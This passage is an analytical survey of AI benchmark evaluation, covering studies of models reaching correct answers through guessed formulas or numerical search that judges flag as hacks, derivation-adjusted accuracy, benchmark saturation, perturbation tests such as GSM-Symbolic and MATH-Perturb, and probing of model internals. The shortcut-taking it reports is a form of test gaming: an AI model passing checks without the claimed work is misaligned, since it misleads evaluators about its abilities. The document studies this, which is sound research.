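This reported rate is below $r$ only when $r$ exceeds about 30 percent. A true rate of 10 percent would be reported as 21 percent. The panel probably flags fewer solutions wrongly in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious-looking ones among the 300. A separate correction for that sampling also raised an earlier judge's estimates in all three subjects. The rates may well be too low on average, but a low rate for a particular model could still be an overestimate.

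The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 percent at olympiad level and 37.4 percent on HLE. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, since the judges were not told which answers were correct. For the strongest current version of each model family, the rates were 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 percent. PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems, had the lowest rate of the difficult benchmarks (16 percent), so difficulty is not the only factor.

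To see how much hacks raise scores, Ren and colleagues define derivation-adjusted accuracy, which gives credit only when the answer is correct and the solution is not a hack. If $C_i$ is 1 for a correct answer, $H_i$ is 1 for a hack, and there are $N$ problems, it is

$$\mathrm{DAA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i\,(1-H_i)$$

The table gives percentages for seven of the 11 models. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often a flagged solution had the right answer.

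| Model | Accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers only | Adjusted accuracy | Flagged solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 | 46 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 21 |
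| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 5.7 | 7 |

Between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of the answers scored as correct came from flagged solutions. The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini. Gemini may have had an advantage, though, because both remaining judges had to agree to flag its solutions, while two votes out of three were enough to flag GPT-5.5's.

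Weaker models took these shortcuts more often, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply get better at gaming exams as they improve. Rates also mostly fell from one version to the next. With a single outside judge for each family, they fell from 49.5 to 37.0 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7 to 13.4 percent between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3 percent in version 4.5 to 20.4 percent in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2 percent in version 4.8, which was also less accurate.

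Shortcuts lead to correct answers more often when stronger models use them. GPT-4.1 used shortcuts in most of its solutions, and nearly all of those solutions were wrong. GPT-5.5 used them much less often, but almost half of the answers it reached that way were correct. As models improve, shortcuts may become rarer but still produce a substantial number of correct answers.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

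Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding the shortcuts. They had the three judging models make about 1,000 attempts at hard problems under a standard prompt and four stricter ones, which allowed a model to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The strictest prompt required the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Flagged solutions | Adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
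|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Credit only for reasoning that forces the answer | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Name the method, then mark the steps | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

The researchers argue that forbidding guesses should have raised adjusted accuracy if the models could have derived the answers they were guessing. It hardly rose, so they conclude that the lost points had come mostly from shortcuts. That conclusion is reasonable for the milder prompt. But under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, and 3.4 of those came from solutions that the judges had accepted as sound, so the prompt also discouraged some legitimate work.

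On olympiad-level mathematics, one of the prompts raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9 to 56.2 percent. This may mean that at least some models had guessed at problems they could solve properly. But the researchers wrote the prompts and the judges' instructions from the same expert labels. A model told what counts as a proper derivation may just produce text that looks more like one, and text of that kind fooled the judges most often.

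### When searching is a fair method

The main example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number $N$. The model reasoned that six numbers so close together must all be near the sixth root of $N$, which is about 200,162. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, multiplied runs of six primes, and found one that gave $N$. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the expected number theory and checked only that its candidate matched the product.

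A smaller version shows why that second reason is weak. Suppose the product of three consecutive primes is 1,009,091. Its cube root is about 100.3, the nearest primes are 97, 101 and 103, and these multiply to exactly 1,009,091. Every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, so no other three primes can work, and the match is a complete proof. The same is true of the six primes, and the paper's own rules allow testing candidates when it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive.

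In the thallium and circle examples, by contrast, the check left other answers open. Whether a search is a shortcut therefore depends on what it proves and on what the question is for. A chemist identifying the contents of a bottle may accept any reliable method, but an examiner testing derivation would not. Models taking HLE aren't told that search is forbidden. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score would show expert performance on closed-ended academic questions. A conclusive search doesn't undermine that claim, but it does undermine the stronger claim that the model can derive results as an expert would.

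Ren and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the purpose of the question. An early version of the judge flagged 75.5 percent of solutions to questions that test recall, even though those questions called for remembering the answer. They advise against using the measure on subjects that rely on recall.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in 2024, makes guessing harder by asking for answers such as large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. A blind guess at a 12-digit number, for example, has practically no chance of being right. But a model may still guess a formula and calculate the number from it, as in the circle problem.

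Making answers hard to guess also doesn't prevent search. Nobody could guess the six primes, but a model can test every candidate against the product given in the question. To prevent this, a designer has to make the number of candidates enormous or leave out any quick way to check them. Ren and colleagues found fewer hacks on benchmarks that ask for formulas than on those that ask for whole numbers or the name of a compound. They call this suggestive because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

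### What keeps a benchmark useful

Writing harder questions is only one way to delay saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 text benchmarks to find out which features go with a longer life. Their saturation index depends on the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}$$

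Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The usual formula for uncertainty divides by $n$, but the researchers used $\sqrt{n}$ instead to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results.

That choice strongly affects the index. If the top five models score between 47.5 and 52.5 percent on a test of 2,500 questions, the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation in the study. With the usual formula, it would be nearly zero. The two formulas rank the benchmarks similarly, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated therefore depends on the formula, and comparisons between groups of benchmarks are more trustworthy. Larger tests had lower saturation, but this is partly because the index is calculated using the number of questions,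 $n$.

Saturation levels were similar in the 52 public benchmarks and the 8 private ones, whose questions are hidden, though with only eight private benchmarks the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis nevertheless gave more weight to hidden tests "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index as saturated. The two positions are compatible because hiding a test can make scores more believable by keeping models from memorizing answers, while models still improve until they all score about the same.

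Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, and a few, including BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks also tend to be older, so Akhtar and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of expertise and age. They had no hypothesis about filtering questions against models, and many expert-written exams, including HLE, are also filtered this way.

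## Changing questions instead of removing them (2019–2026)

A filter would delete a reading question about which river runs through Paris, because a model can answer it without the passage. The designer could instead keep the question but replace the city and river with invented ones. A model would then have to read the passage to learn the river's name, no matter how much it already knows.

A perturbation test changes an item in a controlled way and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. For example, renaming a person in an arithmetic problem should leave the correct answer unchanged, while replacing "more than" with "less than" should change it. The paired images that Goyal and colleagues collected for visual questions worked this way.

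McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, brought the idea to natural language inference. They suspected that models used rules of thumb, such as accepting any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, so they built a test set, HANS, with many items on which these rules fail. For example, "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" contains every word of "The pilot thanked the nurse" but does not entail it. BERT did very poorly on HANS, and in later tests by Le Bras and colleagues, RoBERTa scored below 30 percent in two of HANS's three categories.

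### Scoring whole groups

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that experts make small edits to existing test items, whereas HANS is a separate set of items. An item and its close variants form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right.

Consistency can differ greatly from average accuracy. Suppose 100 questions have four variants each, and a model gets 80 percent right on every variant. It misses 20 questions each time, and the result depends on how much those misses overlap:

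| Where the misses fall | Questions with all four variants right |
|---|---|
| On the same 20 questions every time | 80 |
| At random | about 41 |
| On 20 different questions each time | 20 |

In general, if $a_i$ is the accuracy on variant $i$, the share $c$ of fully correct groups lies between these limits:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-a_i)\Bigr)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\min_i a_i$$

Scoring by consistency also removes most lucky guesses. Random guessing among four options gets 25 percent of single items right, and only 0.4 percent of groups of four. However, consistency scores are comparable only between groups of the same size, because a model that gets a random 2 percent of items wrong will be consistent on 92 percent of groups of four but only 36 percent of groups of fifty.

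### New names and numbers in old problems

Arithmetic problems suit this approach because a program can calculate the new answer after an edit. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template sets conditions on what can fill the blanks, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals.

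GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of questions, made by adding clauses. In one problem, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The next version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. The hardest version also takes 25 percent off any bill over $10, lowering the answer to $18. A final set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that is meant to be irrelevant.

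The researchers tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of them.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
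| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one cause. They also hypothesized that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

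The scores for extra clauses are weak evidence for that hypothesis. A problem with more steps is harder for anyone, so a lower score doesn't imply that the model used a shortcut, and o1-preview did about as well with two extra clauses as without them. Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. Gemma-7b and its chat version scored 50 and 33 percent on the original questions, but the table gives both exactly 25.6 percent on the new ones. Gemma-7b's apparent fall of 24 points is the largest of all.

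### Whether the drop was real

The smaller drops could be due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 85 percent will often score between 78 and 92 on 100 questions, a range that includes Phi-3-mini's first two scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treated the score on the original questions as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this and argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores.

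Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results were not significant under those assumptions. They replied that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so any variation is a warning sign. They showed that Gemma2-9b sometimes failed on renamed versions of questions it had solved. Their reply is in effect an argument for scoring consistency, and it is a good one when only the names change. When the numbers change too, an ordinary arithmetic slip can also cause inconsistent answers.

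Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, separated the two effects for 20 of the open models. They found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question containing 5, 40 and 300 gets about 4.8. With $\gamma$ for this total and $p$ for the probability of a correct answer, their statistical model is

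$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Variant}+\beta_2\,\gamma+u_{\text{template}}$$

"Variant" is 1 for a new question and 0 for an original. The last term accounts for some templates being harder than others. If $\beta_1$ is clearly negative, the model does worse on new questions even after the correction for larger numbers.

Without that correction, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new questions, compared with four after it was applied. One of the eight, phi-2, also stopped doing worse when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. For five others, the drop was no longer significant whenever the researchers reworded the worked examples, which suggests that these models are sensitive to the prompt's format.

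Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim was premature. But if new names and numbers had no effect, about one model in 20 would show a significant difference by chance, so eight such models are good evidence that some models are affected. A drop that isn't significant may also be real but too small to detect with 100 templates.

### When the irrelevant clause looks relevant

The drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be due to chance. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

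A reader may wonder why the question mentions the small kiwis if they don't matter. In another item, someone buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official solution ignores the donation, but a student who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might take it into account.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GSM-NoOp is not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses meant to be irrelevant for 945 questions. On the full set, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked every clause and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, scores fell by zero to two points, which is within the range of chance.

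This is strong evidence that recent models can ignore a clause that is clearly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount on a larger order than the one in the question. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused all the other failures. The audit was strict enough to reject a clause about last month's sale price, which most careful readers would ignore. GPT-5.5 ran the audit, and if it misjudges relevance in the same way as the models being tested, it will remove the items they get wrong. The drop also disappeared when Claude Opus ran the audit and kept 36 percent of the clauses, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus is also a language model. Scores from people on the rejected items would help settle whether ambiguity caused the failures.

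### Edits that break the memorized method

A model that has memorized a method rather than an answer can still solve a problem with new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still works after the simple edit but not after the hard edit, which changes about as little text. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, all of which change the answer.

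In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three are sitting next to one another is 10 out of 120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must be sitting next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in about a third of those failures it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

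These are some of the results, in percent. The models could not run code, because a brute-force search solves many of the problems.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Scores on the hard edits can't be compared directly with scores on the originals, because Huang and colleagues designed the edits to require harder mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes the added complexity. To estimate how much of the drop came from memorized methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude's to memorization. With so few cases, the true shares could be much higher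 or lower.

Two other comparisons avoid the problem of difficulty. In one, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped models on many of the hard edits but made them fail others they had solved without the original, so most models gained less than five points overall. Since the edited problems were the same both times, added difficulty can't explain the new failures, although some may be ordinary variation between attempts.

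The other comparison is between the 164 problems that came from MATH's training set and the 115 that came from its test set. The simple edit lowered the accuracy of MetaMath-13B, a model specialized in mathematics, from 32.3 to 7.3 percent on the training problems, but raised it from 5.2 to 7.8 percent on the test problems. Because the edit was equally simple in both groups, this is clear evidence that the model had memorized training problems. For o1-mini, the simple edit made almost no difference in either group.

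### Fresh questions from a public generator

A designer can go further and generate every question from scratch. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this with programs for 44 tasks in three groups: Easy (such as sorting and averages), Medium (number sequences) and Hard (puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi). Each program takes a random seed, creates a problem and calculates every valid answer. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 88.4 percent on Easy, 61.6 percent on Medium and 50.3 percent on Hard.

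The BeyondBench paper estimates that each of its tasks has more than $10^{15}$ possible versions, too many for a model to have memorized. Some of that variety is superficial. A Sudoku with its digits swapped is still the same puzzle, and renaming the pegs in the Tower of Hanoi doesn't change the moves. Even so, web search raised GPT-5's score by at most 1.5 points on BeyondBench's Hard tasks, compared with 16 to 17 points on three fixed mathematics benchmarks.

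Even when the test questions are fresh, a developer can train on the generator's output, because the generator is public. To measure the effect, Srivastava and colleagues generated 66,000 problems with one seed, fine-tuned five models on them and tested the models on problems from another seed. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training for three of the models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
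|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.5 → 78.2 | 20.8 → 51.4 | 8.1 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 → 89.2 | 30.3 → 68.4 | 16.4 → 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.5 → 94.2 | 63.4 → 81.4 | 52.1 → 66.8 |

The exact gains are uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B's three scores after training average 62 percent, for example, but the paper gives its overall score as 57.4.

A model can improve on unseen problems without learning a genuine algorithm, because problems from the same generator share patterns, such as the range of sizes and how often each answer occurs. Srivastava and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer, from the absence of test problems in training, that the models could improve only by learning such algorithms. Small models learned similar patterns from VSI-Bench's templates, and a new seed wouldn't have removed them. Learning the required answer format explains little of the improvement, since Qwen2.5-7B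 already followed it more than 90 percent of the time.

The smaller gains on Hard tasks are also inconclusive. The researchers attribute them to the tasks being NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. But the test cases are small. The logic problems in one task have at most eight true-or-false variables, so there are at most 256 combinations to check. Other tasks, such as finding the order that multiplies a chain of matrices in the fewest operations, have well-known efficient methods. The gains may instead be smaller because small models are bad at long calculations.

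Whether such an improvement is real learning depends on how far it extends beyond the training problems. A model that has learned to sort should be able to sort longer lists than it trained on, and lists from a different program. It should also fail a blind test, where the list is missing. BeyondBench's retraining experiment changed only the seed. Mirzadeh and colleagues came closer to the longer-list test by training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. The model improved slightly on new problems with one extra clause but got worse on problems with two, so what it learned was narrow.

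### Mapping the causes

Changing the numbers in GSM8K questions was meant to make them unfamiliar, but it also made the arithmetic harder. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, propose that researchers draw such possibilities as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the language of causal inference, an edit is an intervention, written $do(\cdot)$ because the researcher sets a value instead of observing it. The effect of changing a factor $F$ from $f$ to $f'$ is

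$$P(\text{correct}\mid do(F=f'))-P(\text{correct}\mid do(F=f))$$

They describe three common patterns. In confounding, a known third factor influences both the question and the score. In mediation, a cause works partly through an intermediate step, as when a problem affects a model's answer through the wording of the prompt. In a spurious correlation, two things occur together because of an outside cause, usually unknown, such as a habit of the people who wrote the questions.

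The new numbers in GSM-Symbolic can lower accuracy by making the questions less familiar or by making the arithmetic harder. The correction by Długosz and colleagues removes the effect of harder arithmetic, which is right for measuring memorization. An estimate of how a model will do on ordinary new problems should include both effects, because real problems contain large numbers too. A single score drop can't measure both memorization and performance on new problems, and the graph makes it clear which one a study has measured.

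Leeb and colleagues also use a causal graph to reconsider the "competency problems" of Gardner and colleagues, in which no single word should predict the label. Gardner and colleagues showed that small edits remove such cues most effectively if they flip the label exactly half the time. Their proof unrealistically assumes that the edited word is independent of the rest of the text. Leeb and colleagues point to later work that reaches the same goal without this assumption, but by changing how a model trains rather than by repairing a benchmark.

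Drawing a graph doesn't establish that its arrows are right, and Leeb and colleagues accept that the data often fit several graphs. In one of their examples, a study found that models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training data. Frequency may be the cause, or something else may make a number both common and easy. An experiment would have to vary how often a number appears in training to tell the two apart.

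### What an edit can show that a deletion can't

Editing a question so that its shortcut leads to a wrong answer tests whether a model that sees the full question uses the shortcut. Deleting the question leaves this unknown. Editing also keeps the question in the benchmark, so the benchmark still tests easy skills.

When researchers change questions instead of removing them, the result depends less on which models existed when they built the test. A filter keeps the items that one model failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage and raises the share of items with wrong labels. GSM-Symbolic and MATH-Perturb did not choose edits by whether a model failed them, so neither problem arises in the same way. Changing questions helps most with knowledge-based shortcuts, because a stronger model can find shortcuts that a weaker filtering model missed. For example, knowing more about Paris doesn't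 help a model name an invented river.

But an edit tests only the factor it changes. A model that still answers correctly when names and numbers change may depend on another pattern that the edit left unchanged. If the model fails, the edit may have made the question harder or less clear. Simple edits to familiar problems also stop being informative once models handle them easily, as o1-mini did with those in MATH-Perturb. The most convincing results come from comparisons with a control, such as applying the same edit to problems the model had trained on and problems it had not.

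## Examining how the model reached its answer (2022–2026)

A blind test shows that a model can answer a question without part of the input, but not how it answers when it has the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. A learner who sees only half of each example has to use the giveaways, but one who sees whole examples may still learn to do the task properly.

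To find out which happens with models, they trained RoBERTa on complete SNLI items. They then picked test items that were likely to contain a shortcut, because a hypothesis-only model or a model that only counts short word sequences had labeled them correctly. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote its premise to change the correct label, so any shortcut in the hypothesis now led to a wrong answer. In one item, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

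RoBERTa labeled about 73 percent of the 300 edited items correctly, compared with 16 percent for the word-counting model. RoBERTa must have used the premise on most of them, even though a copy trained only on hypotheses had scored 70 percent on the ordinary test set. Results were similar on 300 items from a related task. RoBERTa did poorly only on items whose label changed from "neutral" to "entailment", scoring 42 percent. It may have learned to treat the added details typical of neutral hypotheses as unconfirmed, even when the new premise confirms them.

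Other models and datasets may give different results. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that models trained on full inputs may still rely on only one part of the input, depending on the task and the data. Srikanth and Rudinger call blind tests "agnostic warning signs", which seems right. A filter that deletes every item with a high blind score will therefore delete some items that models were answering properly.

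### Reading a variable and changing it

Mechanism-focused evaluation usually examines a model's internal processing instead of its answers to edited questions. As a neural network processes a sentence, each layer represents each word as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. If the probe predicts accurately on new sentences, the activations contain information about that property.

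The network may not use the information, though. Suppose a tiny network has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". One activation, $a$, is 1 when the subject is plural, and another, $b$, is 1 when the nearest noun is plural. The network writes "are" whenever $b$ is 1. A probe can read the subject's number perfectly from $a$, which makes it look as if the network has learned grammar. But changing each activation in turn reveals the shortcut, because only $b$ affects the verb.

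Changing activations in this way is called an intervention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a language model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been using that information.

### Two networks that write database queries

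In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose scoring models on how they reach their answers as well as on the answers themselves. They demonstrated this with two copies of a small language model (33 million parameters) that turns English requests into database queries. For example, the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should produce a query for the column "website" in the table "backup". The request uses synonyms, so the model is meant to look up the real names in the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns. They trained one copy with the schema in every prompt and the other without it.

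| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct (%) | Names correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1 | 93.5 |
| No | Yes | 10.4 | 83.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.0 | 40.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0 | 99.1 |

The network trained and tested without a schema got 93.5 percent of the names right. It must have learned which names usually go with which English phrases, so it would be unable to handle a database that used different names.

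To examine the mechanism, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had the correct name in the schema, and the other had a different word in its place. They measured how strongly a network preferred the correct name by subtracting the wrong name's score from the correct name's score, using the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. If $d$ is this preference, the effect of changing the word is

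$$\Delta_i=d(\text{original prompt}_i)-d(\text{altered prompt}_i)$$

A network passes on a pair only if it meets three conditions:

1. The change matters. $\Delta_i$ is larger than 0.4 in either direction.
2. The effect has a location. The researchers run the altered prompt again, but at one layer they replace the activations for the changed word with those from the original prompt. At some layer, this must undo at least 90 percent of the effect.
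3. The location is consistent. The layer that works for the most pairs must also work for this one.

The network trained with the schema passed on 76 pairs and the other network on 59. The difference is probably not due to chance, and it remained between 10 and 20 points when Habibi and colleagues tried other thresholds. They conclude that their checks detect a failure that accuracy does not show.

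But a network trained without schemas still passed 59 percent of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a network has learned to use one. The first condition counts a shift in either direction, so a network can meet it when an unfamiliar word merely disrupts its processing. The second condition may add little, because the two prompts differ by only one word. Restoring that word's activations at an early layer nearly restores the original prompt, so any network that reacts to the word at all should recover. This fits the finding that the earliest layers, 0 to 2, accounted for 89 percent of the schema-trained network's passes.

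Ordinary accuracy also separated the two networks better than the researchers suggest. They compare the 17-point gap in passes with a gap of about five points in names, but the gap in whole queries was 22 points. Removing the schema at test time separated the networks even more clearly, because the one that relied on it then got no queries right. The case study is good evidence that a single accuracy figure can hide a shortcut, but weaker evidence that researchers needed to look inside the network to find it.

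Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on networks whose mechanism is already known. They also warn that replacing activations can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so an effect may recover through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### Ignoring a picture that is there

Some models fluently describe images they were never given, which raises the question of whether they also ignore images they are given. Since a model's answer alone can't settle this, *Mirage Probes* examines the activations of open models for signs of it.

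They first needed examples of both behaviors, so they ran each question with and without its image. They labeled the answer given with the image a "mirage" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They left out other cases. To keep a probe from learning which topics go with which label, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for two wordings that received opposite labels with the same image.

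They tested three models but dropped one because its answers almost never mentioned that the image was missing. For comparison, they trained Naive Bayes, a simple word-based classifier, on the text of the answers. The table shows the percent accuracy on the paired data of probes that read a layer's output. Guessing would score about 50.

| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
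| Ovis2.5-2B, words only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, words only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The probes beat the word-based classifier in every comparison. The margin was clear on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, but only one to three points in two of the other four comparisons. The activations therefore contain some information about the label that the classifier couldn't get from the words.

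Another probe, which used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, did much better, reaching 97.4 percent for Ovis on VQA-RAD. That result is less impressive than it looks because the probe may just be detecting refusals. The label depends on what the model wrote without the image, and if the model wrote that it couldn't see anything, the activations from that run probably reflect that.

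The researchers propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, "textual biases", the model answers from the question's wording and general knowledge. In the second, "spurious images", the model internally represents a picture that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. Rewriting the questions could remove the first kind but would not remove the second.

Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged that 98 percent of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage answers needed the image, compared with 58 percent for MMMU-Pro and 50 percent for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much a question's text helps a model find the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

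$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q)=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. On average, the text of VQA-RAD questions made the right answer less likely, which suggests that mirages on that benchmark come from something other than the question text. But the other two benchmarks are multiple choice, and listing the right answer among the options may by itself raise its probability.

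One test result went against the proposal. If mixing the two kinds of mirage makes them hard to detect, training only on questions that need the image should help, but accuracy on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA stayed around 60 percent. The researchers reply that the questions people think require the image may not be the ones for which a model needs it.

The labels are also uncertain. Many VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that reads the X-ray correctly will often give the same answer it guessed without the image, and the method may then mislabel that answer as a mirage. The researchers call the two kinds a hypothesis and accept that their main claim "remains correlational". To test for causation, they would have to alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model starts or stops using the image.

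### Asking for the rule

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI evaluation should borrow its methods from the study of animals and infants. Her *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, cites Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A committee declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or the questioner didn't know the answer. He had been reading facial expressions to know when to stop.

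Mitchell concludes from cases like this that researchers should test rival explanations with control experiments, vary the questions to check robustness, study how a model achieved its score, and analyze errors as carefully as successes. Mitchell considers more rigorous methods a greater need for the field than harder benchmarks.

Mitchell's group applied this to ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles, related to the ARC benchmark, that test simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group asked three models for both the new grid and the rule in words, then sorted the rules into those that matched the designers'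 intention, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

The models received the grids as numbers, with each color assigned an arbitrary number. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the numbers that appeared least often and returned the second smallest. This gave the right grid, but the result depended on which number stood for which color.

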